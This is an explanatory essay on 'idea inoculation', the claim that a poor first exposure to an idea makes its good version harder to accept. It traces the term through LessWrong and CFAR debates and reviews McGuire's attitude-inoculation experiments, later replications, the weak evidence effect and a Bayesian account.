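# Idea inoculation: the claim that a weak first exposure makes a good idea harder to accept

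## What the claim says and where the term came from

**Idea inoculation** is the claim that a person who first meets a garbled or badly argued version of an idea becomes less likely to accept the good version later. The name comes from medicine, where a dose of a mild germ protects the body against a dangerous one. Here the bad version of the idea plays the part of the mild germ. The term appears mainly on LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion about reasoning, and among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good, and then do it), who use it when they argue about how widely to publicise unfamiliar ideas.

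A woman might hear from a schoolmate that evolution means monkeys turned into people, remember that there are still monkeys in the zoo, and conclude that the theory is silly. Ten years later, a biologist on a train starts carefully explaining common descent and natural selection to her. She stops listening at the word "evolution" because she thinks she already knows what it means and what is wrong with it. Her objection was a good one against the version her schoolmate told her.

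The story has the two exposures that idea inoculation requires, a poor one and then a good one, but it lacks a comparison. Suppose Ann and Ben start out with the same views and the same knowledge. Ann meets a poor version of an idea and later a good version. Ben meets only the good version. Then:

effect = Ben's acceptance of the idea − Ann's acceptance of the idea, both taken after the good version.

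If the difference is positive, the poor version has inoculated Ann. If it is zero, the poor version did no harm, even if she found it unconvincing. If it is negative, the poor version made the good one easier for her to accept. Ann's rejection of the good version is not enough to show inoculation, since Ben might have rejected it too. Likewise, the woman on the train might have dismissed any biologist, whatever her schoolmate had told her. Anecdotes about idea inoculation nearly always lack a comparison case like Ben.

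The word "poor" also has several meanings. It can refer to a bad argument for a sound conclusion, a distorted account of the idea, or an accurate account that is much too short. People who use the term "idea inoculation" have shifted between these meanings since early on.

### Alexander's cowpox

LessWrong readers had the idea before they had a settled name for it, and they trace it to *The Cowpox of Doubt*, a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander describes an "inoculation effect", known to psychologists, in which a person who meets several weak arguments against a position becomes immune to stronger ones. In his example, somebody tells a Christian that Jesus is merely a copy of the warrior-god Mithras. The Christian opens a book on Near Eastern history and finds that the claim is false. He now associates atheists with that claim and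 is more sceptical of the next argument against his faith.

Alexander adds that the effect works below the level of conscious thought, but he gives no evidence for this, and the example can largely be explained without it. The Christian checked a claim, found it false and, fairly sensibly, thought less of the people who make such claims.

The example also differs from the case of the woman on the train. The Christian is defending an existing belief, whereas she had no theory of her own about where species come from. And the next argument against Christianity may have nothing to do with Mithras, rather than being a better version of the same argument. The Christian still brings to it a low opinion of the conclusion and of those who argue for it.

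Alexander's main worry is about people who spend their time debunking beliefs that never tempted them. The essay opens with an acquaintance explaining rationality to friends by pointing at creationists, homeopaths and people who think the moon landing was a hoax, which makes Alexander cringe. He argues that such debunkers come to think that all false beliefs are obvious and that only other people hold them. They also get away with sloppiness. His example is the ordinary sceptic who says that no study has ever found homeopathy effective, when dozens have, some of them large, randomised and double-blind. Alexander does not believe in homeopathy, but he objects that the sceptic reached the right answer without looking at the evidence and will now treat every controversy the same way.

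Alexander argues that the public becomes immune to doubt by repeatedly defeating weak challenges to what it already believes. He grants that trusting one's doctor is probably a good idea, and he expects no effect on dispassionate disputes, such as those between rival theories of the universe. His worry is about a habit of mind, so even a perfect experiment on Ann and Ben, using two versions of one idea, would not settle whether he is right.

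### Sabien and the Center for Applied Rationality

By 2016, people on LessWrong were using the term in an argument over whether the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) should put its methods online. CFAR is a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that ran workshops on solving problems and thinking more clearly. According to the *CFAR Handbook*, written by former staff member Duncan Sabien and posted in 2022 under the name CFAR!Duncan, its aim was to develop "simple, concrete concepts and techniques" that people could apply to their own problems and goals. Sabien's introduction stresses that the workshops made people try the techniques, because knowing how to exercise does not provide the benefits of exercise.

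A LessWrong member who had never attended a workshop compiled CFAR's techniques from videos, blogs and other websites into the long *Unofficial Canon on Applied Rationality*. Sabien, then a new instructor, replied with three worries. One was that the material is hard to learn from text, just as karate is. Another was that readers skip parts, quote out of context and pass on whatever is pithy, so each copy is likely to be worse than the last. The third was idea inoculation, a concept Sabien assumed was already familiar. Someone who had seen a distorted version of the curriculum, or had tried and failed to learn it from text, would be much less receptive to better explanations afterwards. For this reason, the instructors often asked participants not to read a section of the workbook until after the class on it.

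Sabien believed that if a nearly-right version of the curriculum trended online for a single day, it might turn enough people against rationality to cancel out everything CFAR had done. No measurement supported this belief. In the same reply, Sabien conceded that the problems were matters of degree and that some people had plainly learned from written material. Sabien did not ask the compiler to take the post down. The compiler added a warning that learning from the descriptions alone might be "unhelpful, arduous or even harmful", explaining that the material is hard to learn correctly. The warning does not mention idea inoculation. A former participant who also gave money to CFAR saw no net harm in unofficial compilations and expected written material to complement the classes.

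The claim suited CFAR, which had workshops to fill. Sabien denied that money was among the top five reasons for holding the material back, and CFAR's later conduct partly supports this. The handbook has been available as a PDF since 2020. When Sabien and the LessWrong team republished it, a reader asked how CFAR felt about "knockoff" workshops and was told that CFAR was very happy for others to teach its techniques, provided they credited the source and made clear that they were teaching their own version. CFAR would probably not have welcomed this if it expected one bad copy to undo its work, though asking teachers to label their versions suggests that some of the worry remained.

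### Inferential distance

In the reply, Sabien mentioned "inferential distance" as a separate concern, meaning the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the idea being explained. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on artificial intelligence and rationality whose essays LessWrong developed around.

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that people habitually underestimate this number for an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and everyone in the band had the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they might want to drink from it. Listeners were seldom more than one step away. In such a world, anyone who says something with no visible support or cannot see what is obvious is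 a liar or an idiot.

Today a scientific conclusion may be a hundred steps from anything a layman takes for granted. Yudkowsky's example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". A physicist who has absorbed the history of science from Newton to Einstein finds this a powerful argument. Someone without that history finds it mildly interesting at best, and thinks the biologist who relies on it so heavily seems infatuated with a pet theory. The biologist, in turn, decides that non-scientists are idiots. In Yudkowsky's experience, explainers usually take one step back when they need to take two or more. Telling the audience that they are a dozen steps behind doesn't help, because they will find it condescending.

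The story about ancestral bands is speculative, and Yudkowsky presents it as what he thinks rather than as something he has tested. The observation that matters for idea inoculation is that explainers stop too soon and do not notice, and one can accept this without having a view on the story.

### The post and its readers

"Idea Inoculation + Inferential Distance" is a LessWrong article about the term, signed Conor Moreton, a byline linked to Sabien. One reader restated its main claim with approval, writing that if you explain a complex idea quickly or badly, the listener stores a misrepresentation of it and is more likely to dismiss your argument in future because he mistakes it for something worse.

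The two ideas fit together because a long distance gives an explanation more places to go wrong. As a toy calculation, if a listener has a 0.9 probability of grasping each step, independently of the others, they will grasp an idea one step away 90 per cent of the time and an idea ten steps away about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Skipping steps to save time does not help, because the listener must then guess what was left out.

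Inferential distance and idea inoculation are worse together than separately. Inferential distance alone only slows explanation, because a lost listener can try again later, and idea inoculation alone is a reason to explain carefully. But an explainer who underestimates the distance does not realize that the listener is getting a garbled version of the idea, and the failed attempt then makes the idea harder to accept next time. If both claims are true, listeners are least likely to give a fair second hearing to the ideas that most need one.

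Readers received the post warmly, and the site's editors featured it for connecting ideas that the community had discussed separately. One reader thanked Moreton for introducing the term to LessWrong, saying that the community had known the idea since *The Cowpox of Doubt* but had no catchy name for it. This gave Moreton slightly too much credit, since Sabien had used the term in 2016, but the reader also made the better point that a new term needs a standard article with the term in its title. Another reader noted that social scientists had used the term and the concept for some time. This is true of the metaphor, which the social psychologist William McGuire took from medicine in the early 1960s, but he was studying how to protect beliefs that people already hold.

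The objections concerned Moreton's claim that two people from the same town and schools, with the same skin colour, parents in the same economic bracket and a shared habit of reading LessWrong, would probably have little distance between them. One reader thought this gave far too much weight to group identity and too little to what a person has studied or how often he feels curious, and that a class in economics may matter more than a shared childhood. Another reported being much further from childhood friends than from the typical classmate at a coding course in San Francisco. In support of Moreton, a reader found that class background still created gaps between otherwise similar people over how to handle money and what counts as success. A further reply accepted that the passage had weighted some factors over others, but declined to defend the exact weighting.

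The critics seem to be right, and their point strengthens the post's warning. If distance depends largely on what someone has studied, an explainer cannot judge it by how similar the other person seems. An explainer is likely to give an old schoolfriend the short version, even if the two have studied different subjects.

The post, which is the standard article on the harm done by second-hand versions of ideas, has since disappeared from LessWrong, along with most of Moreton's others. People now learn of it largely through second-hand accounts.

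Sabien later wrote about a related problem, without using the term, in an essay on what Sabien calls a *sazen*, a phrase that accurately sums up a concept for people who already know it but gives everyone else nothing, or the wrong idea. One example is "Duncan Sabien is a teacher and a writer". Close friends would recognise this as true, but strangers will picture a typical teacher and a typical writer, and Sabien claims to be a very odd example of both. Sabien's partner, Logan Strohl, summed up a method of inquiry in eight words, then wrote some 14,000 more to keep readers from misunderstanding them. In these cases the first version is merely short, with no error or bad argument, and the listener does not notice that anything is missing.

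Sabien believes listeners often think less of a piece of advice, and of the person who gave it, in the years before it proves useful. But Sabien also compares proverbs to a vaccine, and in this comparison early exposure helps the idea. A saying heard too early seldom prevents the first mistake, but it helps a person recognise the pattern afterwards and so learn the lesson after one painful mistake instead of several. On that account, Ann, who met the thin version first, ends up ahead of Ben. Sabien offers no rule for telling which proverbs or summaries will work this way.

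## What McGuire's experiments found and how far the analogy holds

While most persuasion researchers of the 1950s studied how to change people's minds, William McGuire, then at the University of Illinois, studied how people resist persuasion. He found that people are better at holding on to a belief under attack if they have already seen some arguments against it along with rebuttals. This effect is called **attitude inoculation**, and it is presumably what Alexander meant when he wrote that psychologists knew of such an effect.

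In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. This is easiest with **cultural truisms**, beliefs so widely shared that people have never had to defend them, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People are very sure of their truisms but have no practice in arguing for them, so a strong attack greatly weakens those beliefs. McGuire compared such a believer to someone raised in a germ-free environment. His remedy was to present the opposing arguments in a weak form that, as he put it in a later paper, "stimulates—without overcoming—his defenses". The believer would realise that the belief was open to attack and start preparing to defend it.

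### The Illinois experiment

McGuire tested this on 168 students from the introductory psychology course at Illinois. He used four truisms about health: that everyone should get a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, that penicillin has almost always been a great benefit to mankind, that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and that they should see a doctor at least once a year. The students thought they were helping develop a test of analytic thinking for choosing senior government staff. They read passages of about 600 words, with five minutes for each, and underlined the crucial clause in every paragraph. Then they rated their own beliefs on a 15-point scale, where 15 meant full agreement with the truism.

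Some passages attacked a truism and others defended it. A **supportive defence** gave only arguments for the truism, for example that yearly check-ups catch illnesses early. A **refutational defence** stated two arguments against the truism and then refuted them in detail. Students might read that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors, and then read why neither objection was sound. The attack that followed developed either the same two objections or two new ones, for example that check-ups encourage hypochondria and that they lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment.

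Belief averaged 12.44 when students had read nothing about a truism, and 9.94 when they had read only the attack. When they read a defence first and then the attack, it averaged:

| Defence read before the attack | Attack repeats the refuted arguments | Attack uses new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 11.68 | 11.30 |
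| Refutational, then supportive | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Without a defence, the attack lowered belief by 2.50 points. A refutational defence alone prevented about 89 per cent of that loss when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, and about 1 per cent when it used new ones.

The supportive defence raised belief more than any other treatment before an attack, to 13.48, but gave almost no protection once the attack came. McGuire thought that students had skimmed it because it seemed obvious. It did help when they also read a refutational defence, especially against new arguments. He concluded that the refutation made them want arguments for their belief and that the supportive passage supplied some.

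In half of the conditions, the students read the defence after the attack, and it worked just as well as when they read it first. When the attack used the arguments that the defence refuted, belief ended at 12.31 with the defence second and 12.16 with the defence first. This fits the medical metaphor poorly, because the students may simply have been using the answers McGuire gave them, without building any defences of their own. McGuire suggested that order could hardly matter when everything happened in one two-hour session.

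### New arguments and the passage of time

The result for new arguments matters most to idea inoculation, because a good version of an idea usually brings arguments that the poor version lacked. McGuire's experiments gave conflicting results on this point. In another experiment published in 1961, McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis expected a "generalized immunization effect" that would cover arguments the students had not seen refuted. Their abstract, reproduced in Real Good Center's *Inoculation and Prebunking*, reports that exposure to weakened arguments substantially reduced the effect of the strong ones.

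*Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a master's thesis that reviews McGuire's work, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The attack came a week after the defence. Without a defence, belief fell from 13.23 to 5.73. Among students who had read refutations of arguments that the attack did not use, it fell only to 8.70, so the defence prevented about 40 per cent of the loss. Refuting the arguments that the attack did use did not work significantly better. Students who had read either kind of refutation rated the attack's credibility in the mid-forties out of 70, compared with about 54 among those who had read none.

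McGuire attributed the disagreement to the delay. A student who has never defended toothbrushing needs time to think of reasons for it, and the Illinois students had no time. He predicted that protection against new arguments would first grow and then fade as the urge to prepare wore off. He thought of this explanation after seeing the results, but then tested it. According to Vinson, a 1962 experiment found that refuting arguments different from those in the later attack protected students better after two days than immediately. Protection against the same arguments students had refuted had weakened significantly by the seventh day.

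The two results from 1961 may therefore be compatible, though the delays are still very short. The woman on the train met the biologist ten years after the schoolmate. If the urge to prepare fades as McGuire expected, it cannot explain her response, and we would have to suppose that she remembered the objection itself, or at least the verdict.

Some later evidence suggests that protection spreads even further. *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (*Communication Monographs*, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers inoculated people on one topic and then attacked their attitudes on three others. On two of the three, the inoculated participants changed their minds less than a control group did, apparently because they argued back more. Alexander's Christian does something similar when he resists an argument that has nothing to do with Mithras.

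### The replication and the meta-analyses

McGuire's first experiment with Papageorgis, also from 1961, compared refutational and supportive defences given two days before an attack. Among students who had no defence, the attack reduced belief from 12.62 to 6.64. Belief ended at 7.39 after a supportive defence and at a little over 10 after a refutational one. The attack repeated the arguments that the refutational defence had refuted.

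Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, in *Sixty Years Later* (2023), repeated this experiment as a registered report, which means a journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data. They used one of McGuire's truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics, and a modern one, that investing in education is very important. Their final sample was 679 students at three Dutch universities. Each student read a refutational defence, a supportive defence or nothing, then rated their beliefs, and read the attack two to seven days later.

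Averaged over both truisms, belief fell by 1.40 points after a refutational defence, 2.40 after a supportive one and 2.22 after none. Fransen and colleagues measure these differences with Cohen's f, which compares the spread between group averages with the spread of scores within groups. By convention, 0.10 is small and 0.25 is medium. The advantage of the refutational defence was 0.21 over no defence (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.33) and 0.26 over the supportive defence (0.15 to 0.37). They estimate that the original effects were larger, at 0.43 and 0.34 respectively, though they had to work from McGuire's incomplete statistics.

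Most of the benefit came from the education truism. For antibiotics, belief fell by 1.06 points after a refutational defence and 1.40 after no defence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the texts on antibiotics, which were sixty years old, may no longer have convinced anyone.

These figures measure how far belief fell, but the comparison between Ann and Ben is about where belief ends up, and the effect on that is smaller. The students who read refutations believed the truism slightly less even before the attack, probably because they had just read arguments against it. They finished at 11.51 on a 15-point scale, 0.6 points higher than the students with no defence, who finished at 10.91.

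The effect is modest but not limited to one experiment. In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains, who was also an author of the replication, combined the results of earlier inoculation studies. Fransen and colleagues report that the meta-analysis found an advantage for inoculation of about 0.21 over no treatment and 0.11 over a supportive defence, although some individual studies found no effect or a negative one. The meta-analysis excluded all of McGuire's own experiments because he had published too few statistics, so it is separate evidence for his theory.

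More recent research has mostly studied a different question. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants and found that games and videos about manipulation make people better at telling credible content from manipulative content. That is a different skill from holding on to a belief under attack. If it carried over to explanations of new ideas, it would work against idea inoculation, since a listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones is better able to notice that a second explanation is better than the first.

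### From a truism to a new idea

McGuire's experiments include the comparison that anecdotes about idea inoculation lack. The students who faced the strong attack unprepared correspond to Ben, and those who first saw its arguments in a weak form correspond to Ann. But in this analogy the strong attack corresponds to the good version of the idea, so the analogy holds only if the listener already believes something the idea threatens. That is true of Alexander's Christian but not of the woman on the train.

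According to Vinson, Albert Pryor and Thomas Steinfatt repeated McGuire's method in 1978 with beliefs of three strengths. Students were roughly neutral about the weakest beliefs, which averaged between 7 and 9 on the 15-point scale. Refuting the same arguments protected even these beliefs, both immediately and a week later. Refuting different arguments protected them at first, but not after a week. Supportive defences did not protect them.

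If the same holds for a neutral person who hears a weak case for a new idea along with a rebuttal, he should resist a stronger version of that case, but a week later he should be open to the idea if given different reasons for it. This effect is much narrower than the one Sabien feared for CFAR's curriculum. The evidence for it also comes from one experiment, in which all three kinds of defence gave complete protection to strongly held beliefs, unlike in McGuire's results. Pryor thought the old truisms were no longer truisms and that students now knew arguments on both sides. Fransen and colleagues found much the same when they tested McGuire's truisms on Dutch students, whose average agreement ranged from 6.25 to 11.73.

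Attitude inoculation may also work on people who already hold the view it is meant to weaken. *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on this "therapeutic" inoculation and concludes that it can have positive effects. This conclusion and the results for neutral beliefs make the lack of a prior belief a less serious objection than it first appears.

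McGuire was cautious about going beyond truisms. He expected people with a controversial belief to already know that others attack it, so a refutational defence would add less to their motivation. He also thought it risky to extend his results to people who choose to hear the opposing case, or who hear it from a friend or from an authority in the same room. People often hear the good version of an idea in these ways.

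A harder problem for the analogy is that McGuire's students read a weak argument and then a detailed explanation of what was wrong with it. The schoolmate who tells a girl that monkeys turned into people does not explain the mistake. Unless the girl thinks of a rebuttal herself, she has heard only a weak argument, and she may believe it, forget it or find it mildly interesting.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that listeners often supply their own rebuttal, as she did when she remembered the monkeys in the zoo. McGuire's "active" defences come close to this. Students received a sheet with a truism, a one-sentence argument against it and a blank space for their refutation. According to the figures Vinson reproduces from the first experiment with Papageorgis, belief after the attack was about 9.3 for students who wrote their own refutations and 11.3 for those who read prepared ones. Writing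 prevented about 45 per cent of the loss and reading about 78 per cent. So people's own rebuttals do protect them, though less well than prepared ones.

That attack repeated the arguments the students had tried to refute. In another experiment McGuire also used new arguments, and students who had written their own refutations resisted these better than students who had read refutations. This result is the best support for idea inoculation in his work, because the students came up with their refutations unaided and then faced a case they had not heard before.

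McGuire's explanation of the result fits the woman on the train less well. He thought the writers did better because they had not properly answered an objection, which drove them to look for more arguments. The woman was satisfied with her answer, so she had no reason to look for more arguments in the ten years before she met the biologist. If she stops listening at the word "evolution", it is more likely because she considers the matter closed. The students had also been told to refute the argument, while someone with no stake in the subject may not bother.

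A competent explainer can also respond to the listener's own arguments. McGuire's attacks, as he describes them, built up the objections with factual-sounding detail but did not reply to the rebuttals that students had read. The biologist can ask the woman what she finds wrong with evolution, hear about the zoo, and tell her that people and monkeys are descended from a common ancestor, so there is no reason for monkeys to have disappeared.

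## How a poor first exposure could do harm

The biologist's answer will help only if the point about monkeys is what keeps the woman from accepting evolution. The schoolmate could have made her harder to convince in at least four ways. She may think the biologist is repeating what she heard at school, or that she already understands evolution. She may have become more certain of her view by winning the first argument. Or she may have taken a bad argument as a sign that nobody has a good one. What would win her over depends on which explanation is right, and the last could be true without any mistake on her part.

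### Mistaking the good version for the bad one

A listener who remembers a distorted version of an idea may mistake the good version for it. The biologist says "common descent" and the woman hears monkeys turning into people. If this is what goes wrong, she should repeat the schoolmate's version when someone asks her what the biologist said. The harm should also depend on whether she recognises the idea, so a biologist who starts with dog breeding and never uses the word "evolution" should get a better hearing. A bad argument for a correctly stated idea should not do this kind of harm, because she would already have the right idea in mind when she heard a better argument.

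One reader of the LessWrong post on idea inoculation described a different problem. Students often get a smaller version of an idea before the full one, and lose interest because they think they have "got it". This can happen even when the first version is correct and convincing. Someone who agrees with a one-sentence account of natural selection may be as unwilling to sit through an hour on the subject as someone who finds the idea silly. People affected this way should choose to read less about the idea and change the subject sooner, but the harm should mostly disappear if they have to listen to the end. McGuire's experiments could not have detected it because his students had to read whatever he gave them.

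On LessWrong, the evidence for both explanations is anecdotal. The other two have experiments behind them.

### Winning the first argument

*Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Petty, 2004) describes experiments, first published in 2002, on whether people grow more certain of a belief by defending it. Undergraduates in the main groups read the same proposal to require students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating, and listed arguments against it. The researchers told some of them that it contained the university's strongest arguments, and told others that it contained weak ones, explaining that they wanted reactions to all kinds of points. A control group read an unrelated article.

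The proposal persuaded neither group. Those who thought they had resisted the strongest arguments became more certain of their opinion, averaging 6.16 against 5.10 in the control group. Those who thought they had resisted weak arguments averaged 4.33, not significantly different from the control group. A second experiment showed the same pattern, with averages of 5.39, 4.83 and 4.78.

Another of their experiments comes close to the comparison between Ann and Ben. About 15 minutes after the first message, the students read a second message with new arguments for the exams. Those who believed they had already resisted the strongest case hardly changed their minds. Those who believed they had resisted a weak case changed theirs as much as the control group did, so the first message had not inoculated them.

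This counts against the simplest form of the claim. Tormala and Petty's explanation is that people learn little about whether they are right from beating a weak argument, since they could have beaten it even if they were wrong. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) supports this explanation. In that study, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read a message against the tests. Among those told they had refuted it well, certainty averaged 7.0 if the message was labelled "strong" and 6.12 if it was labelled "weak".

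However, the text was the same in these experiments, so the labels made the difference. A poor version could therefore still make a listener more resistant to the idea if she thinks it is the best case available. A girl may well think so if only one person has ever explained evolution to her.

The labels also affect what students expect from later messages, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a student is told that these are the university's strongest arguments and they don't persuade her, she has a reason to expect little from the next message, however certain she feels. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this inference from that of her satisfaction at having resisted the arguments.

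### What a weak argument implies

Advocates usually give the best argument they have, so a weak one suggests that they have nothing better. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much this should matter:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the idea is sound ÷ probability of the evidence if it is unsound)

Suppose a listener gives an unfamiliar idea a 0.3 probability of being sound, which makes the odds 3 to 7. She thinks that advocates of a sound idea give a strong argument 70 per cent of the time, that advocates of an unsound idea do so 10 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they give a weak one. A strong argument then multiplies the odds by 7 (0.7 ÷ 0.1), and a weak one divides them by 3 (0.3 ÷ 0.9). If the arguments come from different advocates who choose them independently, her belief should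 be:

| Arguments heard | Probability that the idea is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Strong only | 0.75 |
| Weak only | 0.125 |
| Weak, then strong | 0.50 |
| Strong, then weak | 0.50 |

The order makes no difference, because 3/7 × 1/3 × 7 and 3/7 × 7 × 1/3 both come to even odds.

Ben, who hears only the strong argument, ends at 0.75, and Ann, who hears the weak one first, ends at 0.5. The weak argument has inoculated Ann by 0.25 even though she reasoned perfectly, so a gap between her and Ben does not show that she is biased. She is biased only if she ends below 0.5.

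The drop should disappear if she knows that the first speaker explains everything badly. Such a speaker would give a weak argument whether or not the idea was sound, so the weak argument is not evidence either way. Her belief stays at 0.3, and the strong argument then raises it to 0.75, the same as Ben's. So the inference poorly explains the case of the woman on the train, unless she assumed that her schoolmate was passing on biologists' best arguments.

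The weak argument should also hardly matter to someone who can fully check the strong one. Suppose Ann can follow every step of it, so that she would accept an unsound idea only one time in a thousand. The strong argument then multiplies the odds by 700, and Ann ends at 0.990 and Ben at 0.997. Most people cannot check arguments about evolution or economics this well and must rely partly on what others have told them, so they have more reason to remember the bad argument.

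An experiment could test for a bias by having one group hear a weak argument and then a strong one, from different speakers, while another group hears the same arguments in reverse order. If the weak-first group ended with lower belief, the weak argument would have biased their response to the strong one, beyond its value as evidence about the idea. People may give extra weight to whatever they heard last, which would raise belief in the weak-first group and could hide the bias. The experimenters would have to let people stop listening, or they would miss any harm caused by lost curiosity.

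### Experiments on weak evidence

Psychologists have tested the first step in this process, in which a weak argument lowers belief, and call it the **weak evidence effect**. In 2011, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman of Brown University reported five experiments on it. Brown University (2011) gives an example in which people estimated how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some of them first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit. They gave lower estimates than people who had not read about the credit, although a separate group judged that the credit made the outcome more likely.

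Another question concerned the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives the figures in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013). Participants who read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in a close race rated the likelihood of a Republican victory at 56.3 out of 100. Those who had not read this gave 64.8. The effect also appeared when money was at stake. People could choose $10 whatever happened, or $30 if the prediction came true, and those who had seen the weak evidence were less willing to gamble.

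Fernbach and his colleagues think people focus on the cause they are given and forget the others. People who aren't told about the endorsement think of their own, probably better, reasons why Republicans might win. If this is right, the damage should be easy to repair, because a good explanation includes the reasons the listener failed to think of.

According to the abstract, the second experiment ruled out the alternative explanation that people infer from weak evidence that no stronger evidence exists. Several readers doubted this in the comments on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a LessWrong post about the paper. One argued that people typically offer their best evidence for a claim, whether it is factual or political. Another pointed out that such a small tax credit is itself evidence that Congress offers electric cars only token support. *The paradoxical nature of easily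 improvable evidence* (2022) gives the readers some mathematical support, with a model in which weak evidence can lower a purely rational observer's belief if researchers report their results selectively.

The inference does seem to matter when people know who is speaking and why. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 students whether a university should accept a boy called James to study mathematics. The students rated him from 0 to 100 before and after reading a reference. When his mathematics teacher wrote only that James was punctual and tried to look smart, the ratings fell. When the same words came from a tutor who met James once a term, the ratings did not change reliably, though the difference between teacher and tutor was only just significant. When the teacher had first praised James's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings.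 In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), the same three psychologists again attribute the fall to an inference from what the referee left out.

The last of these results shows why the example with Ann requires two independent advocates. Once a teacher has said that James is clever, adding that he is punctual no longer suggests that the teacher had nothing better to say.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) ran the clearest test in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. In a game they invented, two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but a judge cannot. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. If the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick, it supports the claim because it is longer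 than five inches. But if it is the longest of the five, the average is probably below five inches.

The 723 participants first said which stick they expected each contestant to show, then acted as the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, their belief in the contestant's claim averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others averaged 50.1, so the weak stick had no effect on them. Forgetting about other causes does not easily explain why the effect depended on what people expected of the speaker. However, Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations, and they accept that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention or motivation.

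Weak arguments can also reduce support when they accompany a strong one. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, gave people a politician's case for a new railway route. Support averaged 3.75 out of 5 when he gave one strong argument, that the journey would be half an hour shorter, and 3.47 when he added three weak ones, such as that the route would have fewer curves. He gave the strong argument both times, so the weak ones could not have led people to infer that he lacked one. People seem to have averaged the arguments instead of adding them up. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* reports that numerous studies of judgement have found it. But in their experiment on renovating a cultural centre, Obermaier and Koch found that adding three weak arguments increased support from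 3.88 to 4.22. They suspect that participants did not find those arguments weak enough.

These experiments show that a weak argument can lower belief. Their main limitation as evidence for idea inoculation is that they do not follow the weak argument with a strong one for the same claim, so they do not test whether the damage outlasts a good explanation. Tormala and Petty's experiment with two messages comes closest to testing this.

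### Effects that push the other way

A poor first exposure can also help an idea. Another commenter on the LessWrong post about idea inoculation mentioned the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things better as they become familiar, and the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people cannot help believing what they read. According to Gilbert, people initially accept a claim when they understand it, and rejecting it takes further effort that a tired or distracted reader may not make. A garbled version could then leave someone with a vague belief in the idea. The commenter could not say whether a poor first exposure would help or hurt with a given listener, and guessed that it depends on the listener's initial attitude and on how much conscious attention the idea gets. *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) challenges Gilbert's view. If plausibility does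 matter, people are less likely to believe a silly version of an idea just because they read it.

Fuegen and Brehm, in the same 2004 volume as Tormala and Petty, argue that weak arguments can work better than moderately strong ones, because a weak challenge to something people care about hardly provokes them to defend it. In one of their experiments, 88 per cent of chicken and beef lovers said they enjoyed their favourite of the two meats more than the other. The figure was 44 per cent after a dull photograph of slaughtered chickens and 78 per cent after a moderately vivid one. Some of the groups had only a handful of people, so the result is very weak evidence.

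The longest-running debate is about the **sleeper effect**, in which a message that people at first discount becomes more persuasive with time. *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) reported seven experiments with 656 people and found no sign of it after about two weeks. Most of the experiments used attacks on McGuire's truisms about penicillin and medical check-ups.

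Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 17 experiments to find out what produces the sleeper effect, a delayed rise in persuasion. They obtained it reliably when people noted a message's main arguments, then learned of a reason to distrust it, and immediately rated its author's trustworthiness. In the last experiment, which ran for six weeks, persuasion rose significantly when the reason for distrust came after the message, but not when it came before. Pratkanis and colleagues conclude that the reason for distrust fades faster than the message.

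A girl who dismisses evolution because the schoolmate who told her about it is always wrong might remember the claim years later and forget why she distrusted it. But this sleeper effect needs a message that would have been persuasive on its own, and "monkeys turned into people" probably isn't. She also objects to the claim itself, because there are still monkeys in the zoo, and she is likely to remember that objection along with the claim.

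### What speakers and listeners can do

If the woman has a distorted version of evolution in mind, the biologist should be able to find the distortion by asking what she thinks is wrong with evolution. Using a new name for the idea would also avoid the confusion, though she may feel tricked when she discovers that it is evolution. If she has lost curiosity, more explanation won't help, because she has stopped listening. A question she can't answer with her version of evolution might help, such as why whales have the remains of hip bones.

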